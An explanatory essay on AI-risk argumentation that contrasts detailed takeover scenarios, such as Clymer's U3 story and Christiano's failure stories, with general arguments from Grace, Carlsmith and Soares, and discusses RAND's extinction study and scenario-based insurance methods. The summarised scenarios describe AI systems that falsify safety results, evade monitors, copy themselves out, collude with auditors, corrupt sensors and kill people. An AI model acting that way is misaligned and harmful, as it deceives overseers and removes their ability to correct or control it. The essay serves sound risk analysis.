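# Detailed failure scenarios and general worst-case arguments as evidence about AI risk

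## Two ways of arguing that AI could end in catastrophe

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could one day take power away from people, perhaps permanently. Experts disagree sharply. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence, some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The worry has spread beyond specialists. In September 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic publicly warned that there is some chance AI will kill off humanity within a decade, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described the possible routes for general readers.

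People who worry that AI could end in catastrophe make their case in two ways. Some write a detailed scenario, a sequence of events with actors and causes that ends in catastrophe. Others give a general argument, which rests on a few broad assumptions about AI and doesn't specify how the catastrophe would happen.

### One worry, argued twice

The AI safety researcher Clymer, in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, tells the takeover as a story about a fictional company, OpenEye, and its model U3. Almost everything in it has a date. Stripped down, it has six steps:

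1. OpenEye trains U3 by rewarding good answers to programming and mathematics problems, and U3 soon does most of the company's research.
2. U3's goals drift away from the ones its developers wanted. Nobody notices, because U3 reasons in strings of numbers that people cannot read and OpenEye's lie detectors stay silent. Competitors are only months behind, so the company carries on.
3. U3 takes control of the company's computers and falsifies the results of its safety experiments.
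4. Copies of U3 spread to the data centres of several governments, and to hidden computer clusters that U3 pays for with money it makes online.
5. U3 tricks the United States and China into a war and then starts a pandemic.
6. Governments surrender or fall apart. By January 2027 three per cent of humanity is alive, and U3's human recruits are rounding up the survivors.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts set out the general version of the argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) to look for holes in it. "Superhuman" here means somewhat more capable than the most capable human.

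1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed.
2. If people build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems aim for will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

Grace doesn't specify a company, country, date or weapon, and allows the third premise to hold either because AI destroys humanity quickly or because it gradually gathers power and resources.

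Clymer describes one path to catastrophe and calls it "disturbingly plausible", but adds that it is "not a prediction" and that real progress will probably be slower and easier to control. If every step holds up, Clymer has shown that at least one route to catastrophe exists. Grace's premises are about most systems of a certain kind, and each is qualified by a word expressing probability. Refuting step 5 of Clymer's story therefore rules out that story but not similar ones, whereas refuting any one of Grace's premises defeats the whole argument, though it doesn't show that the conclusion is false. Grace's argument is also conditional and doesn't address whether anyone will build such systems, while Clymer has to take a position on that in the opening scenes.

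The general version also leaves out how AI systems would get the access they need to undermine human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three factors that a loss of control would require: systems capable of undermining control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives them the access to do so. Grace's first two premises concern propensity, and the third concerns capability. In Clymer's story, a company under pressure from rivals gives its systems this access gradually.

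### Some terms

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. It requires no malice. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. U3's drift in step 2 is misalignment in a far more capable system, and Grace's second premise is, in effect, that severe misalignment is the normal result.

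Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe: "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". People can survive such a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish between extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, with no say over the future and no way to regain it. They point out that evidence of severe disruption falls well short of evidence for any of these outcomes, because populations are scattered and some would adapt. Clymer's scenario ends in both mass death and disempowerment.

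A threat model describes what someone assumes an adversary or hazard can do. A worst-case bound is a limit on how bad things could get, given only the listed assumptions. For example, a customer-service chatbot with no connection to cloud computing cannot itself start new copies on rented servers, however badly it behaves. That bound is only as reliable as its assumptions, and a chatbot that could persuade an employee to make the copies would get around it.

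A conjunction is a claim that several things all happen, as in Clymer's six steps, and it can't be more likely than any one of them. A disjunction is a claim that at least one of several things happens, so it is at least as likely as each of them. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, classes Carlsmith's argument as conjunctive and that of Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as disjunctive. It also notes that both kinds of model are simplifications, because a disaster might follow from A and B together, or from C alone.

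### Possible, likely, and what to guard against

Much of the disagreement over detailed scenarios and general arguments comes from conflating three questions: whether a catastrophe is possible, how likely it is, and what a safeguard must withstand.

Engineers have long separated questions of this sort. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Probabilistic risk analysis* defines risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, trace these questions to a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick. In the AI dispute, few people doubt that the consequences would be terrible, so the argument is more often about what safeguards to build.

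Evidence that answers one question may not answer the others. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This rating concerns possibility, and they say explicitly that it is not a probability. It grades the quality and direction of the evidence, which came from systems available up to mid-2025. They also don't combine the eight properties into one estimate, because nobody has a validated model of how the properties combine. A reader could accept all of these findings and still assign almost any probability to loss of control, and would have learned little about how strong a safeguard needs to be.

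Insiders' shorthand for the second question is p(doom), a person's best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios collected estimates of 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton also said that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". People also mean different events by "doom", some extinction and others a loss of control over society. Any figure above zero implies that the catastrophe is possible, but the figures come with no account of how it would happen, so engineers could not design anything from them.

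Nuclear security again provides a clear example for the third question. The NRC's *Design-basis threat (DBT)* defines the type, composition and capabilities of the adversary that a plant's security system must protect against. It doesn't include a probability, and the guards must be good enough for that adversary however likely an attack is. An AI company can similarly assume, for a test, that its model is trying to fool the monitors, and check whether they would catch it, without anyone having to believe that the model is actually doing so.

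The forum post *on thinking about ai risks concretely* describes a conversation in which someone asks "ok, but how exactly?" and is told that the how doesn't matter, because you can't say how Magnus Carlsen will beat you at chess but you know that he will. Someone else suggests nanobots. When a sceptic explains why nanobots are implausible, the reply is that the sceptic has missed the point. The post treats this as an aversion to specifics, but it seems at least as much a confusion between how likely a catastrophe is and how to prevent one. The chess analogy is about likelihood, given a far stronger opponent. Someone who asks "how exactly" may want to know what to defend, and the analogy doesn't help with that.

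### How each style leans on the other

Each style contains some of the other. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of steps. In one pessimistic chain, used by 12 speakers, AI systems become vastly more capable and pursue goals out of line with human welfare. They develop subgoals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, a tendency researchers call instrumental convergence when they expect it across very different goals. Most possible goals have no place for humans, so a capable enough system displaces humanity. Spelling out how that conclusion follows would require something equivalent to Clymer's steps 3 to 6.

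Grace found a less obvious hidden step between the first premise and the second. Businesses will want systems that are goal-directed in the sense that they get a job done. The second premise needs systems that consistently take any effective opportunity to push the world toward their goals, because most goals become deadly only in systems like that. A system can be useful without being goal-directed in this stronger sense. Whether training and commerce would lead from the weaker kind to the stronger is a substantive question that the three-line version leaves out.

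Carlsmith spells out more of the steps, using six premises, each conditional on the ones before it: (1) by 2070 it becomes feasible to build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform people at tasks that confer it; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) safe versions are much harder to make than unsafe versions that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing over a trillion dollars in damage; (5) this grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered; and (6) that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability that all six hold at about 5% in April 2021 and above 10% by May 2022. Unlike Grace's argument, this one has a deadline and a damage threshold, but it also doesn't specify a company or a weapon.

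Sienicki and Sienicki give more detail about the later stages. They draw a chain of six links from hazardous AI activity to an existential outcome, passing through real effects, large-scale spread, failed intervention, civilisation-scale catastrophe and failed recovery. They want a separate argument for each link. In their view, a striking result on a reasoning test supports, at most, something near the start of the chain.

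Stories also use general arguments. In step 2 of Clymer's scenario, some of OpenEye's staff whisper about a "ratcheting effect". If good goals have some chance of turning bad at each step of computation, and bad goals persist, then the risk grows with each step. With a constant chance of one in a thousand per step, bad goals become more likely than not after about 700 steps. This general argument depends on the chance not shrinking along the way and on nothing reversing the drift, and the plot cannot establish either condition.

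The scenario relies more heavily on general argument after step 4, where Clymer breaks off to complain about the difficulty of the job. Clymer was 22, had done no serious biology since high school, and was trying to plan a war on behalf of something far smarter. The ending also seemed clear already, since U3 was like a chess grandmaster with an extra queen. Clymer calls this a "superintelligence of the gaps" and finds it unsatisfying, but writes the rest anyway, warning that the guesses are probably far off. Steps 5 and 6 therefore illustrate a conclusion that Clymer had already reached by general reasoning about a stronger opponent. The biological details add very little support to that conclusion, and objections to them barely weaken it.

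The word "scenario" can also describe a general claim. AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments* uses it for the claim that capable AI systems with unwanted goals take control of the future, quickly or slowly, which is close to Grace's argument. The page has a separate heading for evidence that isn't tied to any scenario, such as a survey in which the median machine learning researcher appeared to give extinction a 5% to 10% chance.

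Clymer and Daniel Kokotajlo's team, which wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast with specific dates, want detailed scenarios. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* calls for more concrete cases aimed at outsiders. Dubber and Lazar (2025) also favour detail in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They complain that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on the danger, showed catastrophe to be conceivable without "furnishing action-relevant guidance", and they describe how autonomous cyberweapons could lead to one. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Soares rely mainly on general arguments. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a reason to do so, which is that people cannot predict the particular moves of a system smarter than they are, and this makes concrete stories hard to write. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses stories more narrowly, to test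 proposed safety methods. He looks for a short account of how a method could break (a failure story), then tries to repair the method. Sceptics would give neither style much weight. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that defenders of the general argument have not established instrumental convergence in the strong form they need. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to behave like a normal technology, whose power in the world lags well behind its capability.

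## The case for detailed scenarios

People who write detailed scenarios think they should explain how an AI failure could happen. To describe how an AI system on a company's servers comes to control an army, for example, the writer must decide who connected it to the army, why that seemed sensible at the time, and why nobody disconnected it later. A general argument doesn't require these details. Once the steps are written down, readers can check whether a late step contradicts an early one, compare the early steps with what AI companies are doing now, and look for the point where somebody could have stopped the sequence.

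A scenario can be useful in these ways without being a forecast. Two stories by Paul Christiano show what writing scenarios can produce.

### Christiano's two stories

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) wanted to replace the stock image of a malicious AI that surprises its makers. He described failure in two parts, each with its own mechanism.

Part one starts from a limit on trial and error, which needs results that can be scored quickly. An AI system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work, but it can't learn in the same way to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for her. Machine learning therefore makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure, and only a little better at reaching others. Companies, police forces and legislatures already rely on measurable stand-ins such as profit and reported crime.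 As AI systems work harder to improve these numbers, the numbers become worse guides to what they stood for. Police forces keep complaints down by suppressing them, and advisers convince investors that their money is doing good when it isn't. People notice the early cases and fix the measures, but eventually the fixes become too complicated for people and are left to AI systems, which pursue measurable goals of their own. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really are getting richer for a while.

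Part two concerns systems that seek influence. Training searches a vast number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. If some of them aim at gaining influence, they will score well too, since doing well in training is a good way to get it. Testing for good behaviour doesn't remove these systems, because passing the test also helps them gain influence. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce them. The counting argument for worry is that many different goals would lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes systems gradually, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before any system is sophisticated enough to gain by faking it.

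In the story, these systems behave well as long as doing so benefits them. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster leaves people, for the first time, unable to recover if many automated systems fail together. A few systems stop cooperating, which makes the shock worse. This puts other systems in conditions unlike those they were trained in, and they fail too.

The two mechanisms call for different defences. Better measures would slow the decline in part one but do little about a system that meets every measure in order to gain influence. Part two also includes smaller disasters along the way that people can look for, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. But Christiano points out that a society good at stopping small failures might never see a medium-sized one, so the absence of medium-sized failures would be only weak evidence against the story.

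The later *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) is more specific. "Outer alignment" is the problem of choosing a training objective that captures what people want, and Christiano assumes here that AI systems do keep pursuing the kind of objective they learned in training. The story goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems run factories, shipping and investment funds, and design weapons and further AI systems. A boom follows, and the United States fears that falling a few years behind China would make it irrelevant.
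2. People can no longer follow the reasons for a factory design or an investment, so they judge by results: their bank balances, popular products, war games in which the cities stay safe.
3. Some systems cheat. A financial adviser buys into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city after corrupting the communications that would have revealed it.
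4. People respond with more sensors, audits of the auditors, and heavy penalties for any result that later turns out to be fraudulent. This works.
5. AI systems come to build and maintain the sensors too. Watchdog systems can make any factory sound frightening, and people lose the ability to tell real warnings from empty ones.
6. The machinery for detecting trouble breaks down completely, and none of its reports show it. Machines seize data centres, replace the training data with endless good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

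Step 4 explains why step 6 is odd. By that stage, the forecasting systems would have predicted any disaster visible on camera, and people would have averted it. An open robot uprising would contradict the rest of the story, so the failure has to be one that the sensors miss. It would be hard to infer this from the bare premise that AI systems have bad goals. The constraint also suggests that it is worth protecting people's ability to recognise a real warning without relying on the systems they are checking. In the story, they lose this ability because human thought is too slow to keep up with an automated economy.

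Christiano lists several factors that would change the outcome, the largest of which is speed. He imagines radical change arriving about three years after things become "kind of weird", and thinks the story would be much less frightening if the change took far longer. If the systems had hidden goals, they would probably fail earlier, and extra sensors would help less. If governments were less competent than he assumes, fraud and theft by AI might overwhelm society long before step 5.

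Few accounts like this exist, and Christiano has offered several guesses about why. One is that anything concrete is almost certainly wrong, so writers retreat to vaguer stories. A detailed story written in a reasonable amount of time will also contain mistakes obvious to someone with the right background, which is demoralising, and critics may use them to dismiss the writer's whole view. It isn't clear what anyone would do with the finished story. The work is slow and hard. And many of the people keenest on thinking about the future expect AI to improve so suddenly that there isn't much of a story to tell. Most of these guesses explain why people avoid the work without showing that it is useless, but the first is a more serious objection.

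### Trying to describe extinction

Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote the scenarios in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* to answer the question "but how?". They were partly concerned that even people who privately find such outcomes plausible may feel foolish raising them in a policy debate. Published examples make such outcomes easier to bring up.

One taxonomy sorts every case in which AI leads to the killing of all or almost all humans by who intended to kill: no one, a state, an institution, an individual or small group, or the AI itself. An intention to kill only some people counts if nearly everyone ends up dead. Every such case falls into at least one class, so humanity has to avoid all five. The taxonomy excludes extinction through falling birth rates.

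Critch and Tsimerman's classification is complete by definition, so it doesn't show whether any of the five could happen. The sample scenarios have to show that. In the scenario where no one intends to kill, robots gain legal rights, then take most jobs and many political offices. Humans become a small group of consumers and voters. Landowners find that solar panels pay better than crops, food runs short, and most people starve. In the scenario for states, governments program automatic "red lines" into fleets of military drones. One border violation triggers a counterattack that crosses another red line, and leaders who want to stop the escalation look weak to their own citizens. In the scenario for institutions, robotics companies fight their governments until one company releases a pathogen, planning to bargain with its private vaccine.

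A physical scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND, an American policy institute, were sceptical that AI could cause human extinction and set out to test the idea. The physical scientist, Michael Vermeer, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, so a single good scenario would refute it. They considered three familiar dangers and asked only whether an AI could use them to kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

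Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads in the world, the team expected the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter to leave survivors, because people live in too many places. Pathogens were a plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality, though the AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would also leave survivors, since people could move towards the poles. But a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

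The sceptics found that extinction would be very hard to cause, but they could not rule it out. They concluded that an AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. These findings show where to intervene. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent gases and better pandemic surveillance, all of which would be worthwhile even if AI turned out to be harmless.

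Vermeer also writes that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. Critch and Tsimerman's starvation story challenges extending that claim to AI in general. In their story, nobody sets out to cause extinction or hides anything, because the robots' owners, employers and elected representatives act legally. The RAND team's four requirements describe an attacker using weapons, disease or gases, and the team didn't examine displacement from farmland. Which account is closer to the truth depends on whether people would grant robots property and votes and then fail to take them back. That question is much narrower than whether AI could kill everyone, and readers can identify it only because both groups wrote down their steps.

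Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes a different objection, that once humans have permanently lost control, an AI could spread its attack over any length of time and could make some people kill others, as governments have done in past genocides. This weakens the RAND team's argument about scattered survivors, which matters most if the attack is short. But the objection assumes the loss of control that a detailed scenario would have to explain.

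### Twelve concrete scenarios

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, searched 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies for scenarios they could use in their *Loss of Control Playbook*. A passage qualified as a scenario if it gave either a detailed narrative of the events leading to an outcome or a highly detailed logical argument for how AI could cause it. Forty scenarios fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, but only 12 of those were concrete.

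The researchers counted a scenario as concrete if it described its outcome in enough detail for them to estimate the economic damage. They either used a published estimate for a similar event, such as a pandemic or a blackout, or made a rough calculation. Of the 12 concrete scenarios, four ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the failure of critical infrastructure. The other four involved a war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. The estimated damage ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. All 12 exceeded about $1.4 billion, a threshold the researchers adapted from one the US government has used to identify national-level events. They concluded that writers don't use "loss of control" for mishaps like the one in which a coding agent wiped a company's database against instructions.

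The test measures how much detail a scenario gives about its outcome and ignores how that outcome comes about. Stix and colleagues chose it because most scenarios had several overlapping mechanisms that they couldn't separate consistently. Extinction therefore passes easily, since it is a definite outcome however sketchy the story leading to it, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have distorted their results. They left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain to assess in this way, which would exclude much of what worries Christiano in part one of his 2019 story. A company looking for the step at which to intervene would need a test of causes instead. Still, the count of 12 suggests that the literature is thin even by an undemanding standard.

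### Putting a price on a story

A collection of scenarios doesn't provide a probability or an expected loss. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate these from scenarios. Ordinary risk analysis starts with a list of things that can go wrong. Drug regulators, for example, know what liver damage looks like, so they can concentrate on how often a new drug causes it. Nobody has such a list for advanced AI, and people tend to fill it in from memory, as if nothing could be worse than the worst past event.

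The proposal divides catastrophes into three groups: events that people have observed, events that somebody has imagined but that haven't happened, and events that nobody has imagined. Its model assumes that nobody forgets anything, so events can move only towards being imagined or observed. Waiting for unimagined events to happen would be a slow and harmful way to learn about them. Writing scenarios moves some of them into the imagined group before they happen.

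Carpenter and colleagues borrow their description of losses from insurance. The total loss up to time *t* is

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

Here *N(t)* is the number of catastrophes by time *t*, and *Zᵢ* is the loss from the *i*th one. Both are random. Catastrophes happen at an average rate of *λ* per year and cost *ξ* each on average, so the expected loss per year is *λξ*. If an attack happened once every 50 years on average and cost $100 billion each time, the expected loss would be $2 billion a year. A fuller version of the model adds a steady trend and small continuous fluctuations, and treats observed, imagined and unimagined events separately.

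Their model for the scenarios is an exercise from US terrorism insurance. The federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Program sent insurers a description of a car bomb exploding in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on Tuesday 19 September 2023, at a named street corner. It specified 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium-137, the speed and direction of the wind, and contamination reaching about ten kilometres to the north-east. No such attack had ever happened. The insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' compensation claims. That much detail lets an insurer look up which of its customers are inside the contaminated area.

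Carpenter and colleagues would turn this into a permanent loop for AI:

1. An agency, which could be public or private, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, with actors, actions and the links between them.
2. A separate community of underwriters estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for events that really have happened.
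4. The agency combines the figures for imagined and observed events into one estimate of risk.
5. It publishes the story and the estimate.
6. It writes a new story, and the process repeats.

Writing another scenario and estimating its probability is worthwhile as long as the expected gains, from better estimates and ideas for prevention, exceed the effort required.

In one sample story, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and then spreads it on the New York subway, where 5,000 people ride in the contaminated carriages. Carpenter and colleagues want each story to include at least one point where a different action would have prevented the loss, which in this story is the request to the AI system. If a rule required such a request to trigger a check on laboratories and a warning to transit systems, underwriters could also price a second, less costly version of the story.

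They then calculate what an analyst who skips the exercise would miss. An analyst who notices a fraction *π* of the imagined risk underestimates the expected loss by (1 − *π*)*λξ*. With the figures above, someone who noticed 30% of the risk would miss $1.4 billion a year. The advantage of the exercise is largest at the beginning and shrinks if other analysts get better at imagining disasters on their own.

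This result is weaker than it looks because it measures the shortfall against the exercise's own estimate rather than the true risk. If the underwriters set the probability ten times too high, the analyst who ignored the story could be closer to the truth and still appear biased in the formula. Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes in pricing the losses but assume that these mistakes average out to zero. Insurers can check their hurricane estimates against actual hurricanes, but nobody can do that for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so a shared tendency to guess high or low could persist through every round.

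Separating writers from underwriters is meant to help. Writers can be as gloomy as they like, as long as calm underwriters assign the far-fetched stories a very low probability. But the underwriters read the same vivid stories, which may push their estimates up. For the case where underwriters are calm, Carpenter and colleagues also assume that the underwriters' error shrinks as the imagined calamity grows. There is little reason to expect this, since insurers have the least data on the largest calamities. When both groups are anxious, an inflated estimate could lead a regulator to block a useful technology, as the paper acknowledges. This is most likely in the early rounds.

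The model also assumes that the average loss from a catastrophe is finite, and it isn't obvious what figure to use for human extinction. Carpenter and colleagues warn against using an infinite loss, which would outweigh every benefit of AI however unlikely the catastrophe. Another assumption is that one catastrophe doesn't make the next more or less likely. They concede that real attacks often cluster after somebody discovers a new method, but suggest that the model could accommodate this.

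An AI system that can read the published scenarios might avoid the harms that people have prepared for and choose one that nobody has imagined. Publishing a scenario would then change the risk that the underwriters were trying to measure. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret, which would make it harder for researchers to pool what they know.

The method also deliberately covers only sudden losses, not slow changes in risk. It could assess the final collapse in Christiano's 2021 story but not the years in which people gradually stopped understanding their own economy. The Atlanta exercise doesn't show that the complete loop works, because insurers there estimated the size of a loss, while in the AI version they would also have to estimate its probability, which is harder. Carpenter and colleagues report no trial of the process and say the best way to find out whether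 it is useless is to try it.

### What the EU asks of companies

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) already makes scenario writing part of a safety process for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Companies that sign it must identify the large-scale risks their models pose and develop "appropriate" scenarios for each one. They must always include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They then use the scenarios to model each risk, and must estimate how probable and severe the harm would be.

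The word "appropriate" covers both the number of scenarios and their level of detail, so a company has considerable discretion over both. Signing is also voluntary. As the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, a company may show compliance with the EU's AI Act in some other way, and the European Commission's powers to enforce these rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The main difference from Carpenter and colleagues' proposal is that a signatory can both write its own scenarios and estimate their probability, and it has a commercial interest in low estimates.

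### If every scenario is almost surely wrong

One objection to detailed scenarios is that none will come true as written, and Christiano agrees. He ends the 2019 post by conceding that any precise vision of catastrophe is "highly unlikely", and he placed the 2021 story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations in each of several respects. In the story, alignment is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expected. If those three were independent, the probability of a world at least that unusual in all three would be between 0.1% and 0.8%, and the specific events of the plot would lower it further.

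Defenders can reply that a scenario stands for a class of similar events. The chance of a bomb at that corner in Atlanta at that hour was practically nil, but the exercise was still useful because a bomb a few streets away would cause similar losses and many of the same preparations would help. A scenario's value depends on how much of the story a writer can change before the lesson changes. Christiano thinks his 2021 story would still hold if AI systems worked very differently, including in how much they plan ahead, but not if the speed of progress were very different. This is useful to know because people can observe the speed of progress and perhaps influence it.

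The reply works less well for AI than for bombs. Insurers understand how radioactive dust spreads and know where their customers are, so they can recalculate the losses for a bomb in another city. Most steps in an AI scenario have no equivalent model, so a writer who says that the details don't matter is relying on a general argument that the variants would end the same way. Christiano does this openly. He gives up on any precise vision and falls back on the claim that things will go badly if training routinely produces influence-seeking systems and people cannot select against them.

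Another reply is to write several different kinds of scenario. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, does this in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), which looks back from an imagined future in which advanced AI has turned out very badly. He groups the possible explanations into catastrophic misuse, loss of control, a few people seizing power, a global shift towards authoritarian states, and a "hot mess" with no single cause. He compares them because a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, restricting powerful models to governments and trusted companies makes misuse harder, but it also helps a small group to concentrate power.

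A detailed scenario can lead to a claim that people can check, as Barak's discussion of loss of control shows. He considers *AI 2027* more realistic than the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because it depends less on a sudden jump in ability and more on a series of improving systems inside believable institutions. Both stories depend on AI systems that secretly pursue aims unrelated to their tasks. Barak's impression in July 2026 was that when current models cheat or overstep their instructions, the failure is still related to the task. If that remains true, one AI system can usefully monitor another, since the two won't be working together on a hidden plan. Evidence of such collusion would be a warning that the world was moving towards those scenarios. Because scheming systems would try to hide it, that evidence might be hard to get, so Barak wants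 developers to monitor models throughout training, before they become good at concealment.

He thinks a bad outcome would most likely be a hot mess, and compares it to the First World War, which no government intended to become a four-year global conflict. In his example, people blame AI for job losses and turn against it. Data centre construction slows, computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their richest clients. A terrorist group then uses AI in a serious attack. The US government panics and limits new models to the laboratories and national security work. China starts its own secret programme, each country fears the other, and one of them strikes first while it believes it's ahead. In this scenario, an emergency restriction that would look like a sensible safeguard against terrorism helps cause a war.

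Barak also says that a hot mess is inherently unpredictable, which limits what scenarios can do. If he is right, the most likely kind of catastrophe is also the hardest to describe in advance. More scenarios help only if they reveal different weaknesses. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that blocking an essential step in a pathway reduces the risk from that pathway, but that nobody can claim a lower overall risk without examining the alternative routes and the weaknesses they share.

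Some precautions apply to many routes. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the tools and permissions its task requires, because researchers don't agree on which abilities would lead to a loss of control. Such a limit could interrupt Clymer's story when U3 takes over the company's computers, and Christiano's story before AI systems maintain every sensor. In both stories, though, competition gives people strong reasons to grant the access anyway.

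## The case for arguments that need no scenario

Defenders of general arguments think nobody needs to guess how a far more capable system would act, and they usually explain this with a chess analogy. An amateur can be sure of losing to Magnus Carlsen without predicting any of his moves, and someone who could predict them would be about as good as Carlsen. Yudkowsky made a similar argument about Garry Kasparov in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*.

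Chess ratings show where the confidence comes from. In the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. Carlsen's rating is around 2,840. Against a club player rated 1,600, *d* is 1,240 and *E* is about 0.999. The calculation uses only the results of earlier games. Someone who refused to believe the figure without hearing how Carlsen would win would be asking for worse evidence than they already had, since any particular plan, such as an attack on the kingside, is a guess. Preparing for that attack wouldn't help much either, because Carlsen would notice and do something else.

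The chess prediction is safe partly for reasons that don't apply to AI. Nobody has a rating for a struggle over control of the world. Chess players also start with equal forces, whereas people would start with the power stations, the armies and the off switches. Carlsen would lose to plenty of club players if he started without his queen and rooks, and the analogy gives no way to work out how large a gap in ability would make up for such a handicap. Most importantly, Carlsen is trying to win. The amateur would no longer be confident of losing if Carlsen were a coach who wanted the pupil to do well. So the chess argument explains why people should expect to lose to a far more capable opponent, and most of the remaining dispute is about why an AI system would be an opponent.

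### An ending without a route

Yudkowsky expects an AI to be an opponent, and his argument starts with a map of all possible minds. Humans fill a tiny circle on it, all biological life fills a slightly larger one, and the rest is minds with nothing like our history. An AI could therefore want almost anything. Few of its possible goals require people to exist, but nearly all require matter and energy, which people are made of and are using, so the AI wouldn't need to hate people to be their opponent. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow contrasts Yudkowsky's confidence with Bostrom's caution. Yudkowsky calls everyone's death "the obvious thing that would happen" if somebody built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions. Bostrom wrote only that the outlines of an argument for fearing catastrophe as the default were beginning to appear.

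Soares set out his disjunctive argument in a 2022 essay. For things to go well, he argued, researchers must learn how to give a powerful system acceptable goals, the organisation that builds it must use that knowledge, and the rest of the world must avoid spoiling the result, for instance by building a careless version first. If each had an independent 50% chance, all three would happen one time in eight. The other seven-eighths would be divided among so many failure scenarios that each one looked unlikely. Each scenario a critic refuted would then reduce the total risk only slightly.

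The same arithmetic can favour either side, depending on which outcome is assumed to require many things to happen. Carlsmith's six-premise argument assumes this of catastrophe, while Soares assumes it of survival. Neither choice is evidence for the probabilities used in the calculation, and someone listing many routes to catastrophe can easily count the same one twice.

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish easy predictions from hard ones. For example, anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, but nobody can predict where each molecule will go. They think it is similarly easy to predict that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but hard to predict how. Their main reason is that developers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores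 well, and nobody chooses the goals the system ends up with.

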